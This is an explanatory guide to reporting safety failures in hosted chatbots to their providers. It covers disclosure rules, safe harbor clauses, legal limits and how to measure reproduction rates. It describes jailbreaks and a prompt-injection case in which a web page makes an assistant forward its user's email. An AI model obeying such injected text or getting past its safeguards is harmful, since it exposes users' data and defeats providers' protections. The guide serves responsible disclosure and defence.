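# Reporting safety failures in commercial generative AI systems to their providers

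## Safety failures in hosted models and the reporting rules inherited from software security

In safety reporting, people outside an AI company tell it that one of its systems has behaved harmfully, so that the company can correct the system. The best-known generative systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are hosted models, which run on a company's servers and which people use through an app or an API (the interface through which other software sends requests). An outsider can send prompts and read the answers but cannot inspect the model. Only the provider, meaning the company that develops or operates the model, can change its behavior.

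Reporting safety failures in hosted models is a young practice that has borrowed most of its rules from software security, where researchers have reported bugs to manufacturers for decades. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that many AI researchers did not know of the existing channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that many people who find flaws just post them on social media.

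### What counts as a safety failure

A safety failure is behavior of a hosted system that could harm people or that breaks the provider's stated safety rules, whether or not anyone attacked the system. A security vulnerability is a flaw in code or infrastructure that gives someone access or control they should not have. A single case can be both, because a vulnerability can cause a safety failure.

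| Case | Example | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to an ordinary user | A user describes the signs of a stroke, and the chatbot advises a night's sleep. | Safety failure. Nobody attacked anything. |
| Jailbreak: a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards | A user finds a prompt that draws weapon-making instructions from a model whose provider trained it to refuse them. | Safety failure. The code works as written. |
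| Prompt injection: text from a third party that a model obeys against its user's interest | An assistant reads a web page for its user, follows an instruction in the page and forwards the user's email to a stranger. | Safety failure, and also a security vulnerability where an outsider gains access to data or tools. |
| Data leak | A fault in the app's code shows one customer another customer's chats. | Security vulnerability. People may come to harm, but the model did not cause it. |

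These terms are not standard across the field. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has long mediated between researchers and software companies. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, gives the usual security definition of a vulnerability: a condition or behavior that allows someone to violate a written or unwritten security policy. Longpre and colleagues define a "flaw" in nearly the same words, but they widen the policy to cover safety and other undesirable effects. They reserve "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, and "hazard" for conditions that may lead to one.

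The choice of word has practical consequences. In the survey, the bounty forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are for vulnerabilities, while OpenAI has a separate content-reporting form for safety incidents. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three of them for its bounty, and directs content violations elsewhere. A researcher who calls a harmful answer a "vulnerability" may therefore choose the wrong form.

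### Safeguards, and narrow and universal jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful use. The provider trains the model to refuse certain requests and may also run classifiers, separate programs that scan requests or answers and block the ones they flag. Account monitoring is slower because it tracks a user's activity over time. It can lead to a warning or a closed account.

The layers matter to the reporter because different teams may maintain them. A refusal in the model's usual conversational style probably comes from training, whereas an answer that stops halfway and is replaced by a standard notice points to a classifier, though an outsider can only guess. Monitoring is even harder to judge, since an answer that reached the screen may have raised an alert that the user never sees. It is better to record exactly what appeared and leave the diagnosis to the provider.

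A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behavior, and the provider may be able to fix it by training on that case. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which suggests that the safeguards share a weakness. News coverage often fails to distinguish the two. For example, UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak simply as a way around a model's safety rules.

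A jailbreak is no longer surprising in itself. UKTN reported that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models, had found some form of bypass in every system it tested. Protection varied between companies. In The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI's testers describe getting hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. A provider that receives a jailbreak report will therefore want to know how broad the bypass is, how reliably it works, and how large the capability gain is, meaning how much it helps a harmful user beyond the tools and information already available. Breadth alone does not determine severity, because a narrow jailbreak that gives real help with a pathogen is worse than a universal one that gives only what a search engine would.

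### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Coordinated disclosure means telling the provider first and agreeing with it when and how the finding becomes public. If a flaw becomes public before a remedy exists, attackers can use it and defenders can do little. Keeping it secret permanently is also harmful, because users never learn that they were at risk and the manufacturer has less reason to hurry. CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions that every participant keeps asking: what to do with the knowledge, and who else needs it and when.

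The ordinary sequence runs as follows.

1. **Private report.** The finder, or someone acting for the finder, writes to the vendor (the software world's word for the manufacturer). If the vendor does not answer, or if several vendors have the same flaw, the report can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. **Triage.** This is the first sorting of incoming reports by validity, severity and responsible team. The vendor's analysts try to reproduce the problem and rank it against everything else in the queue. Some reports fail here because they leave out a step, or because the vendor already knows of the flaw.
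3. **Fix.** The vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch, otherwise a workaround. The reporter can check that it works.
4. **Agreed publication.** Vendor and reporter publish an advisory that describes the flaw and the remedy. In CERT/CC's model, installation comes after this step, because the customers who run the software learn from the advisory that they have something to install.

The embargo is the period between the report and publication during which the reporter agrees to keep the finding private. CERT/CC warns that an embargo is more likely to leak the longer it lasts and the more parties it involves. Someone else can also find the same flaw independently. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is usually a reason to publish sooner.

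The formal counterpart to this guidance is ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018), a standard for vendors that choose to practice disclosure. It covers receiving reports and publishing remedies, while a companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the investigation and repair in between. ISO confirmed ISO/IEC 29147 in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

ISO/IEC 29147 requires little of a disclosure policy (a provider's published rules on how to report flaws and what reporters can expect). The contents list of the American edition, ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 29147:2018* (2019), shows one required element, a preferred means of contact. Scope, publication and recognition for the reporter are recommended, and the legal position and disclosure timeline are optional. A company can therefore follow the standard without promising safe harbor, which is a provider's undertaking not to take legal action, or not to close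 accounts, over good-faith research within its rules. A vendor can also have a disclosure policy without a bug bounty, a program that pays for reports within a stated scope.

AI companies have adopted these practices unevenly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) describes security processes around AI as fragmented and finds that vendors differ on whether they acknowledge AI-specific vulnerabilities.

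### Where the fit is poor

Hosted models are in one respect easier to repair than ordinary software. The provider runs the system itself, so a change on its servers reaches every user without anyone having to install it. But the provider can also change the model, its hidden instructions or its classifiers without notice. A failure that a researcher observed may disappear within days, and nobody outside can tell whether the provider fixed it, shifted it to other inputs or only made it rarer. A report on ordinary software can usually cite a version number that identifies the code. A report on a hosted model needs to specify the model, the version, the access route and sometimes the location, but Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems have a proper field only for the model's name.

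Outputs also vary between runs. Many software bugs recur whenever the same input is given under the same conditions, though some depend on timing. A language model typically draws each word from a range of probable ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later. This makes reports harder to triage. If a failure occurs in 5% of fresh attempts, an analyst who tries the prompt three times will miss it about 86% of the time and may close the report as invalid, even though 5% of a popular chatbot's answers is a large number. The remedy is to state the reproduction rate, which is the share of fresh attempts in which the failure occurs. The standard report form that Longpre and Appel propose in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* includes such a frequency.

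A programmer can fix a software flaw by rewriting the faulty line, but a model's behavior comes from its training data, so there may be no line to rewrite. Researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, compared machine learning vulnerabilities with conventional ones and concluded that patches for machine learning systems often fix the vulnerability only in part, and are expensive or considerably reduce performance.

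Prompt injection, the clearest case, resembles SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a command. Developers can stop SQL injection by strictly separating data from instructions, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

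An embargo normally ends when the patch is ready. If no complete patch will ever exist, the reporter and provider have to agree on another end point, such as a date or a partial mitigation. This differs from software security only in degree. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that conventional security also has flaws that nobody can patch, which defenders manage by blocking known exploits, making attacks harder and adding further layers of defense. The paper recommends more care over disclosure in AI because so many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix.

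One failure can also affect several providers. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable, since a weakness in one general-purpose system often turns up in similar ones. (Longpre and colleagues call them "universal flaws" because they occur across systems, whereas a universal jailbreak works across requests.) If a researcher tells only one company and publishes once that company has acted, the publication exposes the others. Software with shared components has the same problem, and ISO regards coordination as especially important in such cases. In AI, however, recipients do not forward reports by default, according to Longpre and colleagues, and whoever found the flaw has to notify everyone. CERT/CC has begun to fill this gap. It now takes in AI flaw reports and can arrange disclosure among the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a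 Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

The evidence of a safety failure may itself be harmful. A software exploit generally needs a vulnerable machine to do damage, but a working recipe for a weapon is dangerous even without the model that generated it. A reporter can break the law merely by keeping or sending sexual images of children as proof. Longpre and colleagues treat these as strict-liability cases, meaning that good intentions are no defense. Of the twelve systems they surveyed, only the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI harms, gave reporters any guidance on such material.

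### Adapting the rules, and the British proposal

There is dispute over whether all this calls for adapting the inherited process or replacing it. *Position* (2024) argues that adaptation is bound to fail for security flaws in AI because some of the obstacles are more than technical. For instance, nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in a model or how to treat the intellectual property involved. This is a fair objection to copying the software rules line by line, but it has less force against the rules as practitioners understand them. According to the introduction to ANSI's edition of ISO/IEC 29147, no single fixed process can suit every disclosure. Private notice, triage and agreed timing do not depend on a patch, so only the parts that do, the end of the embargo and the idea of a finished fix, need rewriting.

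The British government favours adapting software security's reporting rules to generative AI. *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint project of the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC, explores how far cybersecurity methods can help with generative AI. The news aggregator Cyber Tzar (2025) lists a Digit.fyi article about it, *NCSC backs public disclosure for AI safeguard bypass threats*, dated 2 September 2025. The proposal adapts the NCSC's existing vulnerability disclosure toolkit to safeguard bypasses, which include jailbreaks. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* names the two kinds of program proposed as Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. The advice also draws on AISI's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

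The recommendations reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* are mostly about preparation. A developer should define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success. It should review its own safeguards and address the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing the relevant exchange. The two agencies expect such programs to keep safeguards current after release and to encourage responsible disclosure. They also warn that triage can be expensive, that a developer without sound basic security may mishandle reports, and that having a program does not by itself make a model safer.

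The agencies support inviting the public to look for bypasses but do not settle how public and open the programs should be, so the phrase "public disclosure" in the headlines is a little misleading. Their other open questions mostly concern areas where the approach taken from software security fits worst: how to mitigate a weakness after it is found, how developers might cooperate on attacks that transfer between models, and how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used.

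## What a researcher may test, and when to stop

Researchers can also use the clear scope that the British agencies ask for to see which tests the provider has permitted. Someone who gets a harmful answer in ordinary use can simply report it, but deliberately provoking one often breaks the provider's terms of use. A researcher who does so could lose the account or in principle face a legal claim, even if the provider welcomes the report.

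### Checks before the first test

A researcher's first limit is the provider's terms of use, which every user has accepted. OpenAI's terms prohibit bypassing its safety mitigations, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibits jailbreaking its models without prior authorization. A test can also breach the terms without involving a jailbreak. Cohen and Sherrets note in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that providers often ban "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", and that broad readings of these bans deter researchers. The obvious way to measure how often a failure recurs is to run a short script that sends one prompt a hundred times and saves the answers, but a provider could call that automatic data collection.

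A disclosure policy may lift some of these restrictions, but only within its scope. Scope covers both systems and types of finding, so a chat app can be in scope while harmful answers from it are not. For example, in the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March, a researcher can report a prompt injection that makes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) leak its user's data, but jailbreaks are out of scope. "Out of scope" can mean that the provider will not pay for a finding, that it has not permitted the test, or both, so the meaning is worth checking.

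Next, the researcher should check that they are using the right account. Anthropic's bounty rules of 7 May 2026 require researchers to register test accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the platform that hosts the bounty, and to put their HackerOne name in a header on every request. These markers help staff tell a researcher from an attacker. A person who tests model behavior outside the bounty has no such markers, and should at least use a separate account that holds no employer's or customer's data, to limit the damage if the provider closes it. Using a separate account to get around a suspension would be a further breach.

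If the rules are unclear, a researcher should ask in writing before testing. Anthropic gives an address for such questions, and OpenAI refers researchers to a policy that explains how to request authorization.

### Anthropic's safe harbor clause, line by line

The last check is legal, and most researchers rely on the provider's safe harbor for this. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on 14 February 2025, has a two-sentence safe harbor clause, which the company repeats almost unchanged in its 2026 bounty rules.

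| Words of the clause | Effect for the researcher |
|---|---|
| "in our sole determination" | Anthropic alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. It will generally presume so if the researcher follows its guidelines, but it keeps the final decision. |
| "research and disclose vulnerabilities" | The promise covers testing as well as reporting, but only for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's examples are technical, such as misconfigured servers and SQL injection. |
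| "in accordance with this Policy" | A researcher who breaks a guideline can lose the protection. One guideline requires compliance with all applicable laws, which weakens the promise where the law is unclear. |
| "we will not pursue any legal action" | Anthropic binds only itself. Prosecutors and other companies can still act, and closing an account is not legal action. |
| "subject to Anthropic's compliance with applicable laws" | Anthropic will still obey a court order or a legal duty to report a crime. |
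| "unconditional" | A researcher who demands payment or makes threats loses the protection. |

The first line is the most open to criticism. In its guidance on safe harbors, HackerOne advises that a company should not judge good faith unilaterally, and that a company and researcher who disagree should look to established practice in security research. HackerOne also opposes removing protection retroactively. Anthropic's policy is better on this point, because a vulnerability disclosed before a policy change stays under the earlier version. However, the date that counts is the date of disclosure, so a researcher who tests in January and reports in March may be subject to new rules. It is easy to save a dated copy of the policy before testing, but reporting promptly is a better precaution.

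### Where the clause leaves people who test model behavior

Anthropic's 2025 policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and content issues with prompts and responses. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Right after the exclusions, Anthropic welcomes emailed reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues, with enough detail to replicate them. The 2026 rules have the same structure. Anthropic therefore invites the results of testing that its safe harbor does not clearly cover.

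The wording better supports a strict reading of the exclusions, because the promise covers only research on vulnerabilities under the policy, and the policy excludes adversarial testing from that category. A more generous reading treats the exclusions as directions about where to send reports. A company that asks for replicable jailbreaks would look foolish suing the person who sent one, and a court might treat the invitation as permission. Anthropic would probably act as the generous reading suggests, because a single lawsuit would put an end to such reports, but a researcher who counts on that is relying on goodwill.

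A tester is more likely to lose their account than to be sued, and the clause does not mention accounts. Automated monitoring may flag a tester long before anyone reads the report. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Longpre said in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that researchers had lost access in "many companies and cases". Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. These works come from an overlapping group of researchers who campaign for safe harbors, so they are better evidence that suspensions happen than of how often they happen.

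### OpenAI, Google and HackerOne's template

OpenAI gives more protection to people who test models. Under its bounty rules on the platform Bugcrowd, as of November 2025, OpenAI does not pay for jailbreaks and sends reports of them to a separate form, but it promises safe harbor for "model issues research" that follows the policy. The rules also take precedence over any other agreement that conflicts with them, so OpenAI could hardly treat a permitted test as a breach of its terms of use. That is a good argument against a suspension, though a researcher would probably have to make it after the account had been closed.

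OpenAI based these rules on disclose.io, an open project whose standard wording authorizes research under anti-hacking law and waives conflicting terms of service. SecurityWeek reports that the Safety Bug Bounty follows the security bounty's rules, with several additions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes a later revision of the rewards, so the rules may also have changed since the 2025 copy.

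Google's bounty rules have long required that tests break no law and neither disrupt nor compromise data that isn't the tester's own. This requirement binds the researcher without committing Google to anything in return. Google also directs reports of content violations outside the bounty program, so a researcher who plans to provoke such violations should check whether the current rules expressly promise that Google won't take legal action or act against the researcher's account, and ask for that promise if it is missing.

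The most complete wording is in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a template that companies on the platform can adopt. An adopting company agrees to:

- exempt good-faith AI research, on a limited basis, from restrictions in its terms of service and acceptable use policy that would interfere with it;
- bring no legal action and make no report against the researcher, including for bypassing technical protections on the system in scope;
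- help make it known that the research was in good faith if someone else brings legal action, where the researcher asks and the company has the information.

The exemption from the terms comes closest to protecting an account, because a company that has waived a rule has little ground for punishing someone who breaks it. An automated system could still close the account. The statement applies only to research that the tester reports while the program is active, and adopting it does not change a program's scope. If a company adopts the statement but keeps jailbreaks on its out-of-scope list, the researcher should ask which takes precedence.

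Adoption is hard to establish. HackerOne (2026) announced the framework on 20 January and named Anthropic among its customers, but named no company that had adopted it. The AI safe harbor field is blank in Anthropic's program record of 7 May 2026. It is also blank for Anthropic's earlier disclosure program, which the company closed the same day, although that program had HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research switched on (Anthropic, 2026). A blank field is weaker evidence than a "no", and Anthropic may have opted in since. Adopting programs display a badge, so a researcher can check. OpenAI and Google run their main bounties outside HackerOne.

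Researchers are safer with individual permission than with any general clause. OpenAI runs a bounty for biological risks in which accepted applicants may test for jailbreaks under a confidentiality agreement. It also commissions work from a network of outside red-teamers, whom it selects by application. But selecting the testers lets the company control who examines its models and for what. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for broadly scoped disclosure programs with legal safe harbors and standard rules of engagement.

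### Computer-access and copyright law in the United States

The main American statute on computer access, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime and also allows civil suits. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under the CFAA over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. That policy guides federal prosecutors but does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

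The department's language may also miss much of AI safety testing. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked for guidance on AI systems, and she described the industry framework as a response to the lack of guidance. Under HackerOne's definitions, good-faith security research looks for a security flaw or vulnerability, whereas good-faith AI research can also look for an "unintended outcome". Bad medical advice from a chatbot is an unintended outcome but not a security flaw.

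For someone who types prompts into their own account, the CFAA is probably a smaller threat than this gap suggests, because they have a valid login. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to obtain information do not exceed authorized access merely by using it for an improper purpose. Under that ruling, breaking a provider's terms looks more like a contract dispute than a crime. The risk is much greater if the tester enters someone else's account, extracts other people's data or continues after the provider has revoked access.

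Copyright law matters because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and one covers good-faith security research. HackerOne supported a similar exemption for AI research, but the Librarian declined to grant it in October 2024. The Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles researchers described came from the platforms' control over access rather than from Section 1201. It is doubtful that a cleverly worded prompt counts as circumvention under the statute, but AI testers have no express exemption.

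A company can waive its own claims by contract, but not those of a third party. The code-hosting company GitHub, for example, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy, and it waives DMCA claims for circumventing protections on the applications in scope.

### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses account suspensions. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to give suitable independent external evaluators free access to models that may pose systemic risk, to look for dangers after release. The signatories also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, over their assessments or published findings. Closing an account over an unwelcome finding would seem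 to be technical retaliation.

In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use findings as a threat, and they must follow the provider's published disclosure procedure. The promise is stronger than the American clauses but covers fewer people, because it protects only evaluators whom the provider has accepted under its own criteria, not ordinary users who start testing on their own.

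### Minimal proof

Anthropic asks researchers not to exploit a vulnerability beyond what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists, which means stopping once the failure is shown. If a researcher comes across someone else's data, OpenAI requires them to stop, report it at once and delete all copies. Anthropic forbids keeping such data and asks that the report mention the accidental access.

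These rules come from software security, where researchers are tempted to see how much of a database they can read, much as those testing a language model are tempted to see how much it will output. If a provider has trained its model to refuse instructions for a weapon, an answer that clearly begins to give them is evidence that the refusal failed. Asking for the remaining steps adds danger and little proof. If a less harmful request shows the same weakness, the researcher should use it instead.

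Even minimal proof may take more than one attempt, because a single success may be chance. For a prompt injection against an agent, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires the behavior to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Each repeat should be as mild as the first run and stop at the same point. The researcher should also keep the number of runs modest, since Anthropic counts tools that generate substantial traffic as a possible disruption.

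For prompt injection, the researcher should own everything used in the test. To test whether a web page can make an assistant forward email, the researcher can put a page containing the malicious instruction on a private test site, fill a test mailbox with invented messages, and see whether the assistant forwards one to the researcher's second mailbox. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that "victim" accounts in the Safety Bug Bounty must be the researcher's own test accounts. Publishing the instruction on an open page would be reckless, because a stranger's assistant might follow it.

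Permission from one company does not extend to another's systems. OpenAI requires tests involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, to comply with the terms of any third party concerned. Anthropic excludes third-party systems, even those hosted under an Anthropic web domain. Similarly, a provider cannot authorize an attack on a shop's customer-service bot, even if the bot runs on the provider's model. A researcher who suspects that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model needs to check the competitor's rules before trying it.

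### Material that is illegal to create or possess

A researcher must not try to generate sexual images of children, even as minimal proof that a safeguard is missing and even if they expect the model to refuse. A successful test would itself create illegal material. American federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and British law also covers realistic generated images.

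A safe harbor does not protect a researcher who asks a system for child sexual abuse material. American providers must report any apparent material of this kind that they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Anthropic's safe harbor promise is expressly subject to its legal obligations. The center may pass the report to the police, who will see that the account holder asked for such an image. The account holder may not be able to explain until much later that it was research, and that may not be a defense.

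Someone who comes across AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery by accident should stop, make no copy or screenshot, and tell the provider in words which product produced it and when. They should also report it to the national hotline, which is the CyberTipline in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Someone who only suspects that a safeguard against such imagery is weak can report the suspicion and leave the testing to people with legal authority to do it.

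Few people have that authority. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test whether models can produce such images. The amendment would not help a researcher outside an authorized body.

The legality of other material depends more on the country and the circumstances. Making a sexual image of a real adult without consent is a crime in some places, and it wrongs the person shown even where it is legal. In Britain, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist is a crime, though having a reasonable excuse is a defense. A researcher who would need such a defense should get legal advice and the provider's written permission before running the test.

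## Confirming that the failure is real and where it comes from

A single bad answer could be a rare accident, an effect of the researcher's settings, or the output of a different model from the one the researcher selected. The provider's staff will probably consider these explanations first, so the researcher should try to rule them out before reporting.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher notices that in long conversations a chatbot stops offering crisis help to a user who mentions self-harm. OpenAI acknowledged a similar failure in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), saying that ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) includes an exchange in which a chatbot, at the eleventh turn, answered a simulated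 user in distress with sympathy and distractions but no crisis resource. However, an old admission doesn't prove that a failure still occurs. In May 2026, OpenAI announced updates that help ChatGPT notice risk as it emerges over a conversation (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

To test the suspicion, the researcher writes a short and a long version of a script for a fictional user. Both contain the same sentence mentioning self-harm, which comes in the third message of the short version and the fortieth of the long one. A run counts as a failure if the chatbot's reply to that sentence offers no crisis line, emergency number or other way to reach someone who can help. The researcher writes this definition down before the first run, because it is tempting to adjust it after seeing the replies.

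### The checks in order

1. Save the original exchange. Copy the whole conversation as text, including the turns before the failure, and note the time and time zone. A screenshot is a useful addition, but it cuts off context and is easy to edit. API users should keep the raw response, because testing software may relabel parts of it. Anthropic's API, for example, marks a classifier's block as "refusal", while Inspect, an evaluation tool from UK AISI, records it as "content_filter". Illegal material is the exception to this step.

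2. Repeat the exchange in fresh sessions with memory and custom instructions off, so that nothing carries over from earlier chats. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, set up new accounts for their tests of ChatGPT and held every conversation in a temporary chat. If the failure appears only with memory on, it may still be worth reporting, but as a failure that depends on memory.

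3. Record the conditions of every run: the model's name and version, the date, the settings, the subscription plan and the interface (website, phone app or API). *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) has a good example of such a record. It gives the model name requested, the name in the response, the server address and the three-minute window in which all the calls ran, and it marks undisclosed defaults as "unknown". The plan matters because two customers may not get the same model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 26 October 2026 warn that some Plus and Pro users may see a different default in one part of the product.

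4. Vary one factor at a time. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of 18 chatbot APIs with simulated teenagers, failures over diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager merely pushed back on an answer. If the fictional user argues more in the long script than in the short one, the researcher can't tell whether length or arguing caused the failure.

5. Run a harmless control. In the long script, the researcher can replace the self-harm sentence with a request for the number of a tax helpline. If the chatbot fails to give that too, the problem is probably a general loss of quality in long conversations, and the crisis safeguard may be working as well as everything else. For a suspected jailbreak, the control is a harmless question in the same format.

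6. Ask a second person to repeat the test from another account. They need the same permission as the first tester, and should work only from the written instructions, which will expose any missing step. They should also score the saved answers without seeing the first person's scores. The two human graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study agreed only moderately on individual behaviors such as flattery or harmful advice (a correlation of 0.41), so a vague definition of failure can change the result.

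### Why identical requests get different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at temperature zero the software should always choose the most probable word. However, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that the output of some models varied even at this setting.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) traces this kind of variation to batching. A server processes several people's requests together, and the mix affects the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. If two words are almost equally probable, this change can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then diverges. In the paper's runs, only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly, but the verdict on a response changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. A researcher should therefore count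 outcomes, such as whether the chatbot offered help, rather than differences in wording.

Setting the temperature to zero may also have no effect. Most chat apps do not offer the setting, and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a model that ignores it. Requests that set the temperature for that model still go through on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, without an error message. A test record that lists "temperature 0" therefore shows the setting the tester requested, which may not be the one the model used.

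Safety decisions can vary more than the batching results suggest. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four small open-weight models, 20 times each at different temperatures, and found that 18% to 28% of the prompts got inconsistent decisions. Prompts about self-harm were the most stable, but there were only 15 of them. Larsen ran the models on his own setup, so his rates may not apply to a hosted chatbot with several layers of safeguards. For hosted models, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which repeating a prompt to the same version gave a different result 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

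The model itself may change over weeks. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with another benchmark's August results on the same 14 prompts. Under the same model name, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior in August, and roughly the reverse in October. OpenAI can point that name at updated versions, but a dated name may not prevent changes either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the same test of a dated GPT-4o version gave opposite results in May and June 2026. The paper infers from this one case that the model was silently updated.

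Such changes are probably not constant. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes, mostly in open-weight models, so most endpoints showed none. But a tester usually can't tell whether the endpoint they are using has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that nothing in an old test result shows that it is out of date. The researcher in the example should alternate long and short conversations over the same days, so that a silent update would affect both groups instead of appearing as a difference between them.

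### Counting failures in the crisis-help example

The researcher decides in advance to run 20 conversations of each kind, and gets these results:

| Conversations | Failures | Failure rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 14 of 20 | 70% | about 48% to 85% |
| Short | 1 of 20 | 5% | about 1% to 24% |

The interval shows which underlying failure rates are reasonably compatible with the count. If many researchers ran such tests and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is

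$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate, $n$ is the number of runs and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the long conversations, $\hat p$ is 0.70 and $n$ is 20, which puts the middle of the interval at 0.668 and its ends 0.187 to either side. The simpler formula in many textbooks works badly with small samples and extreme rates. For 1 failure in 20 it gives a lower limit of about minus 5%, which is impossible.

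The two intervals do not overlap, so the researcher can say with some confidence that the chatbot fails more often in the long script than in the short one. The observed difference is 65 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 36 to 81 points when the two Wilson intervals are combined using a standard method.

All 20 long runs used one script and one fictional user, so the 70% figure measures how the chatbot varies on that script, not how many real users in long conversations would get no help. The result also doesn't show that length alone is responsible. If the long script spends 39 messages on the user's misery, the chatbot might be reacting to the mood. Running a second long script, this one about cooking but with the same self-harm sentence at the end, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of mood.

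Showing that a failure occurs at least half the time, as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires for prompt injections, is also difficult. That rule would not apply to missing crisis help, but the arithmetic is the same. With 14 failures in 20 runs, the observed rate is 70%, but the interval starts at 48%. If the true rate were exactly 50%, a researcher would still see 14 or more failures in 20 runs about 6% of the time. With 28 failures in 40 runs, also 70%, the interval would be about 55% to 82%, which is entirely above 50%. The researcher has to choose the larger number of runs beforehand, because someone who keeps adding runs and stops as soon as the interval clears 50% will sometimes reach that point by chance.

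### Selective reporting

A tester who makes enough attempts will eventually see a rare failure. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer in 100 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63%. The odds are the same if 100 people try once each. If only the successful attempt appears on social media, readers see a broken safeguard and know nothing of the other 99 attempts. A 1% failure can still matter, but it is a different finding from a failure that happens every time.

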